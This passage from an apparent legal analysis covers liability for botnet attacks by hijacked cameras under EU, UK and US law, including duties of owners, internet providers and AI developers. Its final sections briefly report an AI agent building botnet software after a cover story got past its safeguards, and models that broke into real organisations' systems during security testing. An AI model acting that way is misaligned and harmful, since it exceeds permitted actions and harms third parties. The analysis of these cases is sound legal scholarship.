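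Since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) in the United States and *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) in the UK, a careless manufacturer can be liable to people it has no contract with. Most American states also protect bystanders under strict product liability. If a botnet of hacked cameras shut down a hospital's systems and a patient was physically injured as a result, the patient's claim against the camera maker wouldn't fail just because they had no contract with it. They would still have to trace the injury back through the hospital and the attacker to the cameras.

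The shop may struggle to win compensation because courts in Britain and the United States usually don't award it for pure economic loss caused by carelessness. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable to a factory and ruined the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from further work during the power cut. The shop's €1 million loss is like the £1,767, because the attack stopped its sales without damaging its property.

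American courts often reach the same result. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, even though they accused the company of carelessly causing the leak and their losses were easy to foresee.

The usual reason is that economic losses can spread without limit. When the 2016 attack on Dyn cut off websites, sellers and advertisers that depended on them may also have lost money. If each of them could sue, one flaw in a cheap camera could leave its maker owing many times what the company is worth. This worry is weaker for the shop in the example case, because the attacker chose it as the target and its loss did not spread to others.

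Some courts have made exceptions. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue over business it lost when a chemical accident forced it to evacuate its offices, because the company responsible could foresee harm to that particular group. A camera maker can foresee that a botnet will attack some website, but not which one. English law also makes exceptions where a defendant has taken on responsibility towards the claimant, but the shop and the maker have had no dealings. Lonestar did recover lost profits in England, under Liberian law, but from people who had meant to harm it.

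The shop might do better in continental Europe, since the Directive leaves national rules on fault in place. France has no general ban on recovering pure economic loss, and anyone whose fault causes damage must in principle compensate for it, though the shop would have to convince the court that the link between the fault and its loss was direct enough. In Germany, carelessness alone usually isn't enough to recover such losses, but someone who breaks a law meant to protect others can owe them compensation. The shop could argue that the EU rule against harming networks is meant to protect businesses like it, but a court might decide that the rule protects networks in general and not each website's income. Under EU conflict-of-law rules, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually applies, so the shop's location could matter more than the maker's.

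The three losses compare as follows:

| Loss | EU Directive | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, €1,000,000 | Not covered, but a claim under national law is possible in some countries | Very unlikely | Unlikely in most states |
| Owners, €15 each | Not covered, but the seller may have to repair or replace the camera | Similar claim against the seller | Possible warranty or consumer protection claim |
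| Family, €2,000 | Probably covered | Uncertain | Uncertain, and terms of service may get in the way |

It is uncertain whether the family could claim compensation in the UK. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still applies in Great Britain, covers injury and damage to private property worth more than £275. The Act predates internet-connected cameras, and it is unclear whether deleted home videos count as damaged property. American courts are divided on similar questions.

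### What if the maker is out of reach?

A right to compensation from a camera maker in another part of the world may be worth little if the maker ignores the lawsuit. The Directive therefore gives victims several other companies to sue:

1. The importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable if the maker is outside the EU.
2. If neither exists in the EU, a fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch without owning the product. Ordinary postal and parcel services don't count.
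3. If the victim can't identify any of these companies, the retailer is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
4. An online marketplace is in the same position as a retailer, but only if its listing would make an average consumer think that the camera came from the marketplace itself or from a seller under its control.

A company that puts its own brand on the camera counts as its manufacturer. So does the maker of a defective component, such as the software supplied with a chip, if that component made the camera defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

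Marketplaces have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act when they only connect buyers and sellers, but the rule on fulfilment services can make a marketplace liable if it stores a foreign seller's cameras in its EU warehouse, then packs and ships them. If the seller posts each camera from its own country, the family may have nobody in the EU to sue. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such victims, but they don't have to. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark would go further by making retailers liable unless they show that neither they nor earlier companies in the supply chain were at fault. Reed Smith questions whether that fits with the Directive, which generally doesn't let countries set stricter rules.

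In Great Britain, victims can sue the company that imported the product into the UK or a retailer that doesn't identify its supplier within a reasonable time. American law on marketplaces varies by state. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery from another seller. A year later the Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite result after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control sold on Amazon. In both cases Amazon had stored and shipped the product, which could have made it liable under the EU Directive if there was no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

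### What has happened in court?

No reported judgment seems to have required a camera or router maker to compensate the target of a DDoS attack. Buyers filed most of the known private lawsuits over hackable devices.

Ring, Amazon's camera brand, faced the most prominent lawsuits. In December 2019 an Alabama man sued after a stranger spoke through a camera to his children while they played basketball, and other families brought similar cases. Ring said that customers had reused passwords stolen from other services. A federal court in California sent the buyers' claims to private arbitration because of Ring's terms of service, and arbitration doesn't produce a public ruling on whether the cameras were defective. Customers did get some money through Ring's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. In 2024 the agency sent out more than $5.6 million in refunds, about $48 each to roughly 117,000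 customers. That case also concerned employees who had watched customers' videos.

Buyers whose devices haven't been hacked can struggle to get a court to hear their case. After researchers showed in 2015 that they could take control of a Jeep over the internet, owners sued the manufacturer, arguing that they had paid too much for insecure cars. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because the owners hadn't shown any loss. However, the home security company ADT agreed in 2017 to pay $16 million to settle with customers who said it had hidden how easily hackers could interfere with its wireless alarms.

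These cases were largely about contracts, advertising and proof of harm, so they give little guidance on whether a weak password makes a product defective. Under the EU Directive, a maker can't use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, which removes one of the obstacles the Ring customers faced.

### Should makers pay even without fault?

In *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* (2017), the American lawyer Alan Butler argued that product liability should apply when hackers cause damage through insecure consumer devices. Other legal scholars had doubted that strict liability could work for software, partly because all software has flaws and most software failures cause only economic loss. The objection about economic loss is weaker for connected devices, because a hijacked car or heater can injure someone.

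The main argument for strict liability is that makers can prevent the harm most easily. A maker can give each of 20,000 cameras its own password in the factory, whereas 20,000 owners would each have to change the password themselves, which the camera may not allow. The victims didn't choose the cameras, so they can't protect themselves by buying safer ones. Under strict liability, they also don't have to find out what the maker's engineers knew.

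The size of the liability matters as much as whether the maker has to be at fault. The attack in the example case caused €65.10 of harm per camera, but the Directive probably makes the maker pay only the family's €2,000, or 10 cents per camera. If such an attack hits one in 20 camera models, the maker's expected bill is half a cent per camera, compared with €3.26 if it had to pay for all the harm. If unique passwords cost 50 cents per camera, only the larger bill would persuade the maker to add them. These figures are invented and leave out fines and damage to the brand, but the gap is so large that the Directive alone probably gives makers little reason to prevent botnets.

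Opponents of liability can draw on *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), in which the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability for widely sold products often adds little, because regulation and customers already push makers towards safety, while lawsuits are expensive. The argument about customers is weak for botnets, because buyers can't see the security flaws and strangers bear most of the harm. The argument about regulation is stronger, at least where authorities enforce the rules.

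Compensation claims could also be hard to insure. Insurers can cover house fires because houses rarely all burn at once, but a single flaw can expose every unit of a camera model on the same day. If makers owed every business its lost sales, insurers might refuse to cover them or charge prices that only large brands could afford. Companies that sell the least secure cameras could close down when the first claim arrives and reopen under another name, leaving more careful competitors with most of the cost. Holding the importer liable reduces this problem only if the importer has the money or insurance to pay.

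The example case is also unusually easy because all 20,000 cameras come from one maker. Real botnets contain many brands, and even researchers couldn't identify most of Mirai's devices, so a victim would often struggle to show which makers' devices had sent the traffic.

The eased rules of proof could also burden careful companies. Freeman and colleagues expect these rules to contribute to a rise in claims, and defending a claim costs money even if the claim fails. This objection is weak for a shared password, because the family has to show that the defect exists, and a maker can avoid the dispute by not using a shared password. It is stronger for complicated software flaws, where a careful company may not have been able to prevent every mistake and a court may struggle to tell whether a flaw caused the loss.

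Strict liability and negligence would usually give the same result for the password, since putting the same login on every internet-connected camera in 2027 is careless by almost any standard. Strict liability makes more difference for flaws that a careful maker could miss. Neither rule would help the shop unless the law also changed which losses victims can claim. Capping each maker's total liability for an attack would make the added liability easier to insure, and limiting claims to the attack's direct targets would exclude the long chain of businesses that depend on them.

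## What do owners and internet providers owe?

The traffic that knocked the shop in the example case offline came from thousands of homes and crossed their internet providers' networks. The shop could try to recover its €1 million from the owners or the providers, but would probably fail against both. Owners rarely know that anything is wrong with their cameras, and courts seldom make people pay for what a criminal does with their equipment. Internet providers can do much more about a botnet, but the law mostly lets them choose whether to act.

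### What owners know and can do

Many people never change their router's settings. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) reports that 47% of 3,242 UK internet users had changed none of their router's default settings, and more than 80% still had the factory admin login. In *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) estimated that 91% of their 392 respondents' routers ran on default settings, though they found many respondents through personal contacts, mostly in China. A factory login may be unique to the device, so keeping it isn't always careless, but owners often can't tell whether theirs is unique.

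Updating a device is somewhat easier than changing its password, but not easy. When van Harten and colleagues asked people to check for updates, participants reached the device's own update status in 38 of 84 sessions. In another 19, they updated only the phone app and thought they had finished. Half of the 28 participants blamed themselves for their difficulties, although they did about as well as the others.

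A warning about a specific device gives owners more information to act on. The Japanese service in *Am I Infected?* also told 417 users that they had a vulnerable device. Of the 151 who came back for another check, 75 had improved, a much smaller share than among returning users with malware. The researchers also surveyed warned users whose problem had not visibly gone away. More than half had tried to fix it, and 30% of those who hadn't tried said they didn't know how.

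### The clean-up experiment

The best evidence on warnings comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). The researchers worked with a European internet provider that received daily reports of Mirai infections among its customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The first group received an email. The second was quarantined, which meant customers could open only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The third received no warning for two weeks. The researchers also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a less clear message, and two groups on its other networks who received no warning.

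| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine, clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, earlier message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine cleaned up about seven extra homes out of 40, a difference of 18 percentage points from no warning, but most infections would have disappeared anyway. Email made no measurable difference, and only half of the emailed customers the researchers interviewed remembered receiving it. Organisations don't seem to respond to a single email either. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), organisations that received a report had fixed 52% of their serious weaknesses eight months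 later, compared with 54% for those that received none.

Mirai runs in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it, which probably explains much of the unprompted clean-up. In the laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices caught Mirai again, on average within an hour of a restart. Yet only 5% of the 97 customers showed signs of infection in the following five months, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

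The customers often fixed the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run a virus scanner, but a scanner running on a PC does nothing for a camera. Around 40% said they had disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't know why.

A similar experiment in the Netherlands in 2019 produced a larger gap. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) found that 90% of the quarantined customers surveyed were clean after two weeks, compared with 51% of those who received no warning. Of the customers warned by email, 73% were clean, but a mail server fault left only 11 surveyed customers in that group. Only 24% of the warned customers said they had completed all five recommended steps, though 92% had completed at least one.

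The success rates look more fragile when researchers observe people following the advice. In *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* by Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), 17 customers worked through the same kind of steps on the phone with a researcher. Three changed the suspected device's password, and four completed every step. Fourteen were clean four days later, but three of them had been reinfected within two weeks.

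These rates also depend on the malware disappearing when a device restarts. Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, studied QSnatch, which infects home storage drives and survives a restart. About 30% of customers with infected drives still had it after six months, although most of those interviewed described themselves as technically skilled. The drives' manufacturer recommended 84 actions to remove it. Newer botnets that replace a router's built-in software would probably be at least as hard for ordinary owners to deal with.

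### Is an owner liable to a stranger?

To win a negligence claim against a camera owner, the shop would have to show that the owner owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. All three are difficult. The general British and American rule against liability for strangers' crimes protects owners too, and it is hard to call an owner unreasonable for not changing a password that most people can't find. Causation is difficult because the attacker would still have had 19,999 other cameras if one owner had unplugged theirs.

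Owners' moral responsibility also depends on what they know and can do. They chose the device and benefit from it, which is some reason to expect them to look after it. But it seems unfair to blame someone for harm they couldn't see and didn't know how to prevent. A clear warning changes that, since almost anyone can unplug a camera. An owner who reads that their camera is attacking other people and leaves it running has done something wrong, even if a court would never make them pay. Few owners seem to think in these terms. In the 2019 Dutch experiment, only 11 of the 50 warned customers surveyed gave a social motive for acting, and the most common reason in the quarantine group was to get their connection back.

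No court seems to have ordered a household to compensate the target of an attack launched from its hijacked device. The nearest precedents concern home Wi-Fi that strangers used to share pirated music and films.

Germany took the strictest approach. In 2010 its Federal Court of Justice ruled on a man whose connection had been used to share a song while he was on holiday. He had kept his router's factory security settings instead of choosing his own password. The court held that private users must take the security measures that were customary when they bought the router. It didn't make him pay damages for the piracy, but he could be ordered to prevent a repeat and to pay for the warning letter.

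In 2016 the same court ruled on a film company's claim against another owner, who had kept the long factory Wi-Fi key that came with her router. The court said that keeping a factory password can breach the owner's duty if many units share it, but not if each unit has its own. The film company lost because it hadn't shown that the key was shared. The court's distinction also fits cameras very well. A 2017 reform then largely freed people who run Wi-Fi networks from paying for other users' piracy, although copyright owners can still ask for particular content to be blocked.

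The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016). Tobias McFadden offered free Wi-Fi without a password at his lighting and sound shop near Munich. The court held that he didn't owe Sony damages for a stranger's piracy because he had only passed the data on. But a national court could order him to protect the network with a password and require users to identify themselves before getting the password.

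The clearest case on negligence is American. In 2012 AF Holdings, which held the rights to a pornographic film, sued a California man for leaving his home network open to a pirate. A federal judge dismissed the negligence claim because the man had no legal duty to protect the company's copyright from strangers. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally well to the owner of a poorly secured camera.

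The protection that McFadden relied on might not cover the owner of a hijacked camera, because the camera sends the harmful traffic itself, whereas the owner of an open Wi-Fi network only passes on someone else's data. That difference helps the shop. But the Wi-Fi owners had a setting they could change, and a camera owner may not.

In France, people are liable without fault for damage done by things in their custody, which could help the shop. But French courts have held since a 1941 case about a stolen car that an owner who loses the use, direction and control of a thing is no longer its custodian. Someone whose camera a hacker has taken over could make the same argument.

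### When carelessness reduces the owner's own claim

Owners' carelessness matters more when they are the ones seeking compensation. Suppose the family in the example case had ignored an emailed warning to install an update that would have replaced the shared password. A court applying the EU's product liability rules could decide that the family was 25% responsible and cut its compensation from €2,000 to €1,500. British law also reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, as do most American states, though many of those states give nothing to a victim who was mostly at fault. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally reject a negligence claim if the victim was careless at all.

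The device maker would have to show that a reasonable owner would have acted and that acting would have prevented the loss. A direct warning with an update button is much better evidence of that than a line in the manual, so a maker that warns its customers directly can prevent damage and improve its defence.

### Businesses have less of an excuse

Courts would expect more of a hotel with 200 cameras than of a family with one. A hotel can hire someone to secure its network, keep a list of its equipment and replace devices that no longer receive updates. In Çetin and colleagues' study, business customers stayed infected about three times as long as the households that received no warning, possibly because businesses restart their equipment less often.

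EU law imposes some security duties on organisations that it doesn't impose on households. The NIS2 Directive requires many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cybersecurity risks. Data protection law requires businesses to secure footage of identifiable people, while purely household use is exempt. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this exemption doesn't cover a home camera that films the street.

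These rules mainly protect the organisation's own services and the people in the footage, so breaking them wouldn't necessarily give the shop a claim. Among owners, the shop would have its best chance against a business that had received and understood a specific warning but left the attacking cameras connected to the internet. Even then, courts in Britain and most of the United States are usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss.

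### What internet providers can and must do

More than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai between 2016 and early 2018 were on consumer broadband networks, according to Çetin and colleagues. Only the provider can match such an address to a customer, and it can quarantine that customer's connection without access to the infected device. The attacker then immediately loses contact with the device, even if the owner takes a week to find it. Quarantine can therefore weaken a botnet faster than the clean-up rates suggest.

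The provider is limited mainly by how few infections it knows about. On a typical day, the researchers' monitoring found about 150 infected addresses among the provider's consumer customers, but the reports that the provider acted on covered only about a tenth of them. Better detection could help more than a better warning message.

The law seldom requires internet providers to disconnect infected homes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that only carry traffic are protected from liability for its content, and governments cannot require them to monitor all of it. NIS2 requires providers to manage risks to their networks and tell customers about significant threats, but it has no general rule requiring disconnection. The EU's open internet rules do allow providers to block traffic when necessary for security.

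American providers also have strong protection. In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against AOL by a man whose computer froze after another user sent him a malicious program. He argued that AOL had policed its network carelessly, but the court held that a federal law protecting online services from liability for users' content also covered the program. The shop's complaint about junk traffic would be similar.

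Providers also hold back because of money. About half of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study called the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who only received an email. Of the 97 customers quarantined first, 18 said they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel. The provider bears these costs, while the benefits go mostly to strangers. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable. A rule covering every provider would also remove the fear of losing customers to a competitor that never disconnects anyone.

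### Testing and cleaning devices without asking

Japan's NOTICE programme looks for weak passwords before criminals use them. Since 2019, a government research institute has tried common factory logins on devices across the country's internet addresses. When a login works, the institute gives the device's address to the internet provider, which warns the customer. Logging in to a stranger's device is normally a crime in Japan, so parliament first had to change the law. The permission was due to expire in 2024, but parliament extended the programme and widened it to cover other weaknesses.

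The first results, in June 2019, showed that the institute had got into only 147 devices after checking about 90 million addresses. Later rounds used a longer list of logins and found more. NOTICE also relies on providers to pass on the warnings. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) cites earlier Japanese clean-up campaigns as a sign that providers may lack the incentive to invest much in this. The Dutch and French results suggest that many warnings will have little effect if they arrive by ordinary email.

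U.S. authorities have gone further and changed people's devices. Since 2016, one federal judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hijacked computers spread across five or more court districts. In early 2024 the FBI used this kind of warrant against a botnet of Ubiquiti routers that still had publicly known default passwords. Criminals had built the botnet, and Russian military intelligence had taken it over for spying. The FBI used the botnet's malware to delete malicious files from hundreds of routers and then blocked remote access to their settings.

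The repair was deliberately reversible. An owner who reset the router would remove the block and bring back the default password, leaving it open to another attack. The FBI asked internet providers to help notify owners, who still had to set a new password. The warrant also couldn't cover devices abroad, where most of a botnet like Mirai would be.

People can reasonably object to the state logging in to a camera in their bedroom. Even if officials never look at the video, the owner has to trust that they won't, and the list of vulnerable addresses would be useful to a thief. A remote change could also break a device that someone depends on. Asking for consent first would avoid this, but it would give attackers more time to break in and would miss owners who ignore emails.

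Quarantine seems the best compromise for a device that is already attacking others. The provider can act on outside reports of attack traffic without reading the customer's messages or accessing the device. It should still allow emergency calls and give customers a quick way to reach a staff member, including on weekends. A looser form that blocks only traffic known to be harmful would suit people who work from home. Remote clean-up is easier to justify when the threat is serious, a court has approved the exact commands, and officials can't reach the owners in time.

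### Would any owner or provider pay the shop?

Almost certainly no household would end up paying the shop. An equal share of the shop's €1 million loss would be €50 per camera, less than the cost of finding and suing each owner, and the shop would first need the providers' customer records. The owners also have good defences. They bought a new camera in spring 2027 and had no reason to suspect it, and the hijacking has already cost them €15 each. If the shop identified an owner whose camera was still attacking it, a court in some countries might order that person to disconnect the camera, but this would not repay the loss.

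The internet providers probably wouldn't have to pay damages either. Their customers' cameras sent the traffic, the attacker chose the target, and no general rule required the providers to cut those homes off. The right to sue British telecoms companies over security failures concerns the provider's own network and services, so it probably doesn't cover an infected camera in a customer's home. A provider that received a precise report about its customers' cameras and did nothing for a week would be in a weaker legal position, especially in a country where courts recognise a broader duty of care.

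A provider would bear more responsibility if the hijacked devices were routers it had supplied. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* notes that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers. A provider that sells routers under its own brand takes on the device maker's duties. It can also update those routers remotely, so it would have trouble blaming its customers for insecure passwords.

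## Can victims claim compensation from AI developers?

The online shop in the example case would probably recover nothing from the AI developer. No court seems to have ordered an AI company to compensate the victim of a user's cyberattack, so it is unclear how judges would treat the claim. The closest guidance comes from older cases about guns, cars and social media, and from recent lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and killings. AI companies face more legal risk when their own systems break into someone's computers without a criminal customer's involvement.

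### A negligence claim, step by step

In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability for accidental harm that clearly applies to American AI developers today. To win its claim, the shop would have to succeed on each of five points.

A negligence claim would start with the duty of care. People generally have to take reasonable care not to injure strangers or damage their property. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that AI companies already owe this duty to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk. But courts make exceptions for ordinary sales. A car dealer doesn't have to check that a buyer has a valid driving licence, and the developer could say that selling a subscription is no different. The victim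 could reply that a dealer never sees the car again, whereas a hosted agent runs entirely on the developer's systems. I think the victim has the stronger argument.

Ramakrishnan rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. He accepts that courts may have to limit developers' duty, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can hardly foresee them all or insure against them. In one of his examples, a model teaches a beginner to code, and he later uses those skills to break into a crypto wallet. It would be odd to hold the developer liable for teaching him well. The case for liability is much stronger when an agent builds a working botnet for its user.

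The shop then has to show that the safeguards were unreasonable. American judges sometimes use a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. In the earlier illustration, blocking requests for software that controls hijacked devices was worthwhile unless it cost each legitimate user more than €2,000, while for login guessing the limit was €2. The shop should therefore build its case on the control software and say little about login guessing.

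According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. A developer with no safeguards against botnet software would have a weak defence if its competitors had them. If an attacker fooled a developer's good safeguards, the developer has a decent defence, since the law requires reasonable care, not perfect results. The outcome might depend on how hard the attacker had to try. A jury could well decide that a simple cover story, like the one that worked on Gemini CLI, should not have been enough to get past the safeguards.

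### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Causation is probably the hardest factual point to prove. In Britain and the United States, a victim normally has to show that they would more likely than not have avoided the loss if the developer had taken reasonable care.

In the earlier example, an attacker has a 50% chance of success with AI and a 40% chance without it. Out of 100 such attackers, 50 succeed with AI, and 40 would have succeeded anyway, so AI made the difference in ten of the 50 successful attacks, or 20%. With p₁ and p₀ as the chances with and without AI, this share is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, assuming that AI never spoils an attack that would have worked. The share exceeds one half only if p₀ is less than half of p₁, so the shop would need evidence that the attacker's chance without AI was below 25%.

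A claim against a single developer is weaker. If the developer had refused to help and four out of five attackers had found an equally good tool elsewhere, the average chance of a successful attack would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. Its failure to refuse would explain just 4% of the successful attacks. The shop would lose the whole claim, even though the developer had been careless and had increased the risk.

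Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which the developer could plausibly be liable. A company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that he could not otherwise have written. The shop would need evidence that its attacker also depended on the model, such as records showing that he had failed repeatedly before subscribing and couldn't afford to rent a botnet. The attacker or the developer would hold most of those records. The shop might never find out that the attacker had used AI, or which company's model it was.

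### The attacker's crime and the type of loss

The attacker's crime alone probably wouldn't excuse the developer, since AI companies publish warnings about cyberattacks and can hardly call them unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a flexible idea, and that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. American states could also reach different conclusions about AI developers.

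In Britain and most American states, the weakest point of the shop's claim is that its loss is purely economic. A judge could dismiss the claim for that reason without considering the developer's safeguards. In France, where claims for purely economic loss are possible, the main obstacle would probably be proving causation.

Under existing American negligence law, developers generally have no duty to protect people from purely financial loss, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's malfunctioning AI sales agent has no claim. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should relax this rule for AI. He proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Logging in to 20,000 strangers' cameras would be a crime for a human assistant who knew what was going on, so the proposal could help the shop.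 The developer might answer that the sales agent went wrong on its own, while the botnet agent followed a criminal's instructions. No court seems to have adopted the idea yet.

### Is an AI model a product?

If an AI agent counts as a product, the victim may not have to prove that the developer was careless. It probably does in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive covers software used over the internet and mentions AI systems in its preamble. Companies can't claim under the Directive, so it wouldn't help a shop, but a family that lost its home videos could try to claim if the agent is new enough for the Directive to apply.

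American law is less settled. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that most courts to consider the question had said software was a product only if it was part of a physical one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so there was no final judgment.

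Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. She expects lawsuits to push companies to test their models and reveal what they know about the risks. Ramakrishnan is less enthusiastic because product liability focuses on consumers and wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally or that hackers steal.

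### Is a model defective if it did what the user asked?

Under one American test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A car with failing brakes meets that test, but here the consumer is the attacker, and the agent did exactly what he wanted. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should instead look at what society expects of an AI model, which would be fairer to the camera owners and the shop.

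Most American courts now use some version of a different test for design defects, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Some ask the victim to describe a safer design that keeps the benefits. The family could point to the same agent with a filter that blocks botnet software. This argument is stronger than it would be for a kitchen knife, because nobody can design a knife that cuts only food. The developer would say that the filter also blocks legitimate security testers. The court would then weigh much the same risks and benefits as in a negligence claim, so calling the agent a product might not change much.

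Sharkey also discusses a 2019 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that supplied equipment without the asbestos parts it needed to work. The manufacturer still had a duty to warn of the danger. She concludes that an AI company may be liable for harm that others cause with its model if the company had reason to expect that harm. That may be right, but a duty to warn is little use against a botnet, because the attacker already knows the danger and the developer can't warn the shop in advance.

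The family would also struggle to win compensation in the EU. Under the Directive, makers are expected to allow for some misuse, but its preamble limits this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration while operating a machine. Hijacking strangers' cameras is not that kind of misuse. The family could still argue that the public is entitled to expect an AI agent to refuse to build botnets.

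Some scholars would make developers compensate victims even without proof of a defect, as people who store explosives in a town often have to. Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous things, because they see the danger as coming from how the buyer uses them. Ramakrishnan also objects that the rule would discourage useful features, since a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused a piece of code would have good reason to make its model refuse to provide that code to anyone.

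### Could the developer count as an accomplice?

The shop could avoid the rule on pure economic loss by showing that the developer knowingly helped the attacker. People who take part in a deliberate wrong can owe the victim its lost profits, as the Lonestar case showed. But three Supreme Court rulings have made it hard to treat a company as its customers' accomplice.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the Islamic State group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that the group had accounts, but the relatives hadn't shown that the companies consciously and culpably took part in the attack. Giving the group the same service as everyone else and failing to remove it wasn't enough.

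The court took a similar view of gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. American law largely protects gun makers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that they had helped dealers break the law. The court unanimously held that Mexico's complaint didn't do this, because failing to stop illegal sales is different from wanting them to happen and helping to bring them about.

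The latest ruling, *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), is even less helpful to the shop. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music, and a jury had awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that knowing about the piracy wasn't enough. A provider is responsible for its customers' copyright infringement only if it encourages the infringement or offers a service tailored to it.

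A general-purpose AI agent isn't tailored to building botnets, and its developer usually forbids that use. A victim could fairly reply that an agent gives attackers much more direct help than Twitter did, because it writes the malware and may run it too, whereas Twitter carried messages that other people had written. But someone at the company would still have to know about the botnet. The victim's case would be strongest if an employee saw from a warning that the attacker was building one and kept the account open for the revenue. Even then, a court that extended the reasoning in *Cox* beyond copyright might say that knowledge wasn't enough. A company that advertised an agent for breaking into cameras would have no such defence.

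These three rulings concern federal laws on terrorism, guns and copyright. State courts could be more generous to victims under state law, though they often draw on the Supreme Court's reasoning.

### The lawsuits over users' crimes

Several pending lawsuits blame AI companies for what their users did to other people. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) reports that the family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued in May 2026, claiming that ChatGPT helped the alleged gunman plan it. First County Bank is suing OpenAI over a man who killed his mother, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

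A San Francisco court is handling twelve cases against OpenAI together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly blame ChatGPT for psychological harm to its own users, including suicides. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive business practices and seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

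No one is known to have sued an AI company over a user's hacking. Some incidents could have led to a lawsuit, including the theft of sensitive Mexican data in which the hacker reportedly used Claude. Hacking victims may be less likely to sue because they often don't know which tools the attacker used. The chatbot cases involve deaths, so pure economic loss isn't an obstacle in them. If the Florida State University family wins, the ruling would help the shop argue that developers owe strangers a duty of care, but it wouldn't make lost sales recoverable.

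### When the developer's own system does the hacking

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. The models had been told they were in a simulation. They used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and one scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application.

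A claim over such a break-in would be much easier than the shop's:

| Question | The shop's claim | An organisation hacked during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A criminal customer | The developer's own model |
| What was the possible carelessness? | Weak safeguards against misuse | A test environment connected to the internet |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Quite possibly | Probably not |
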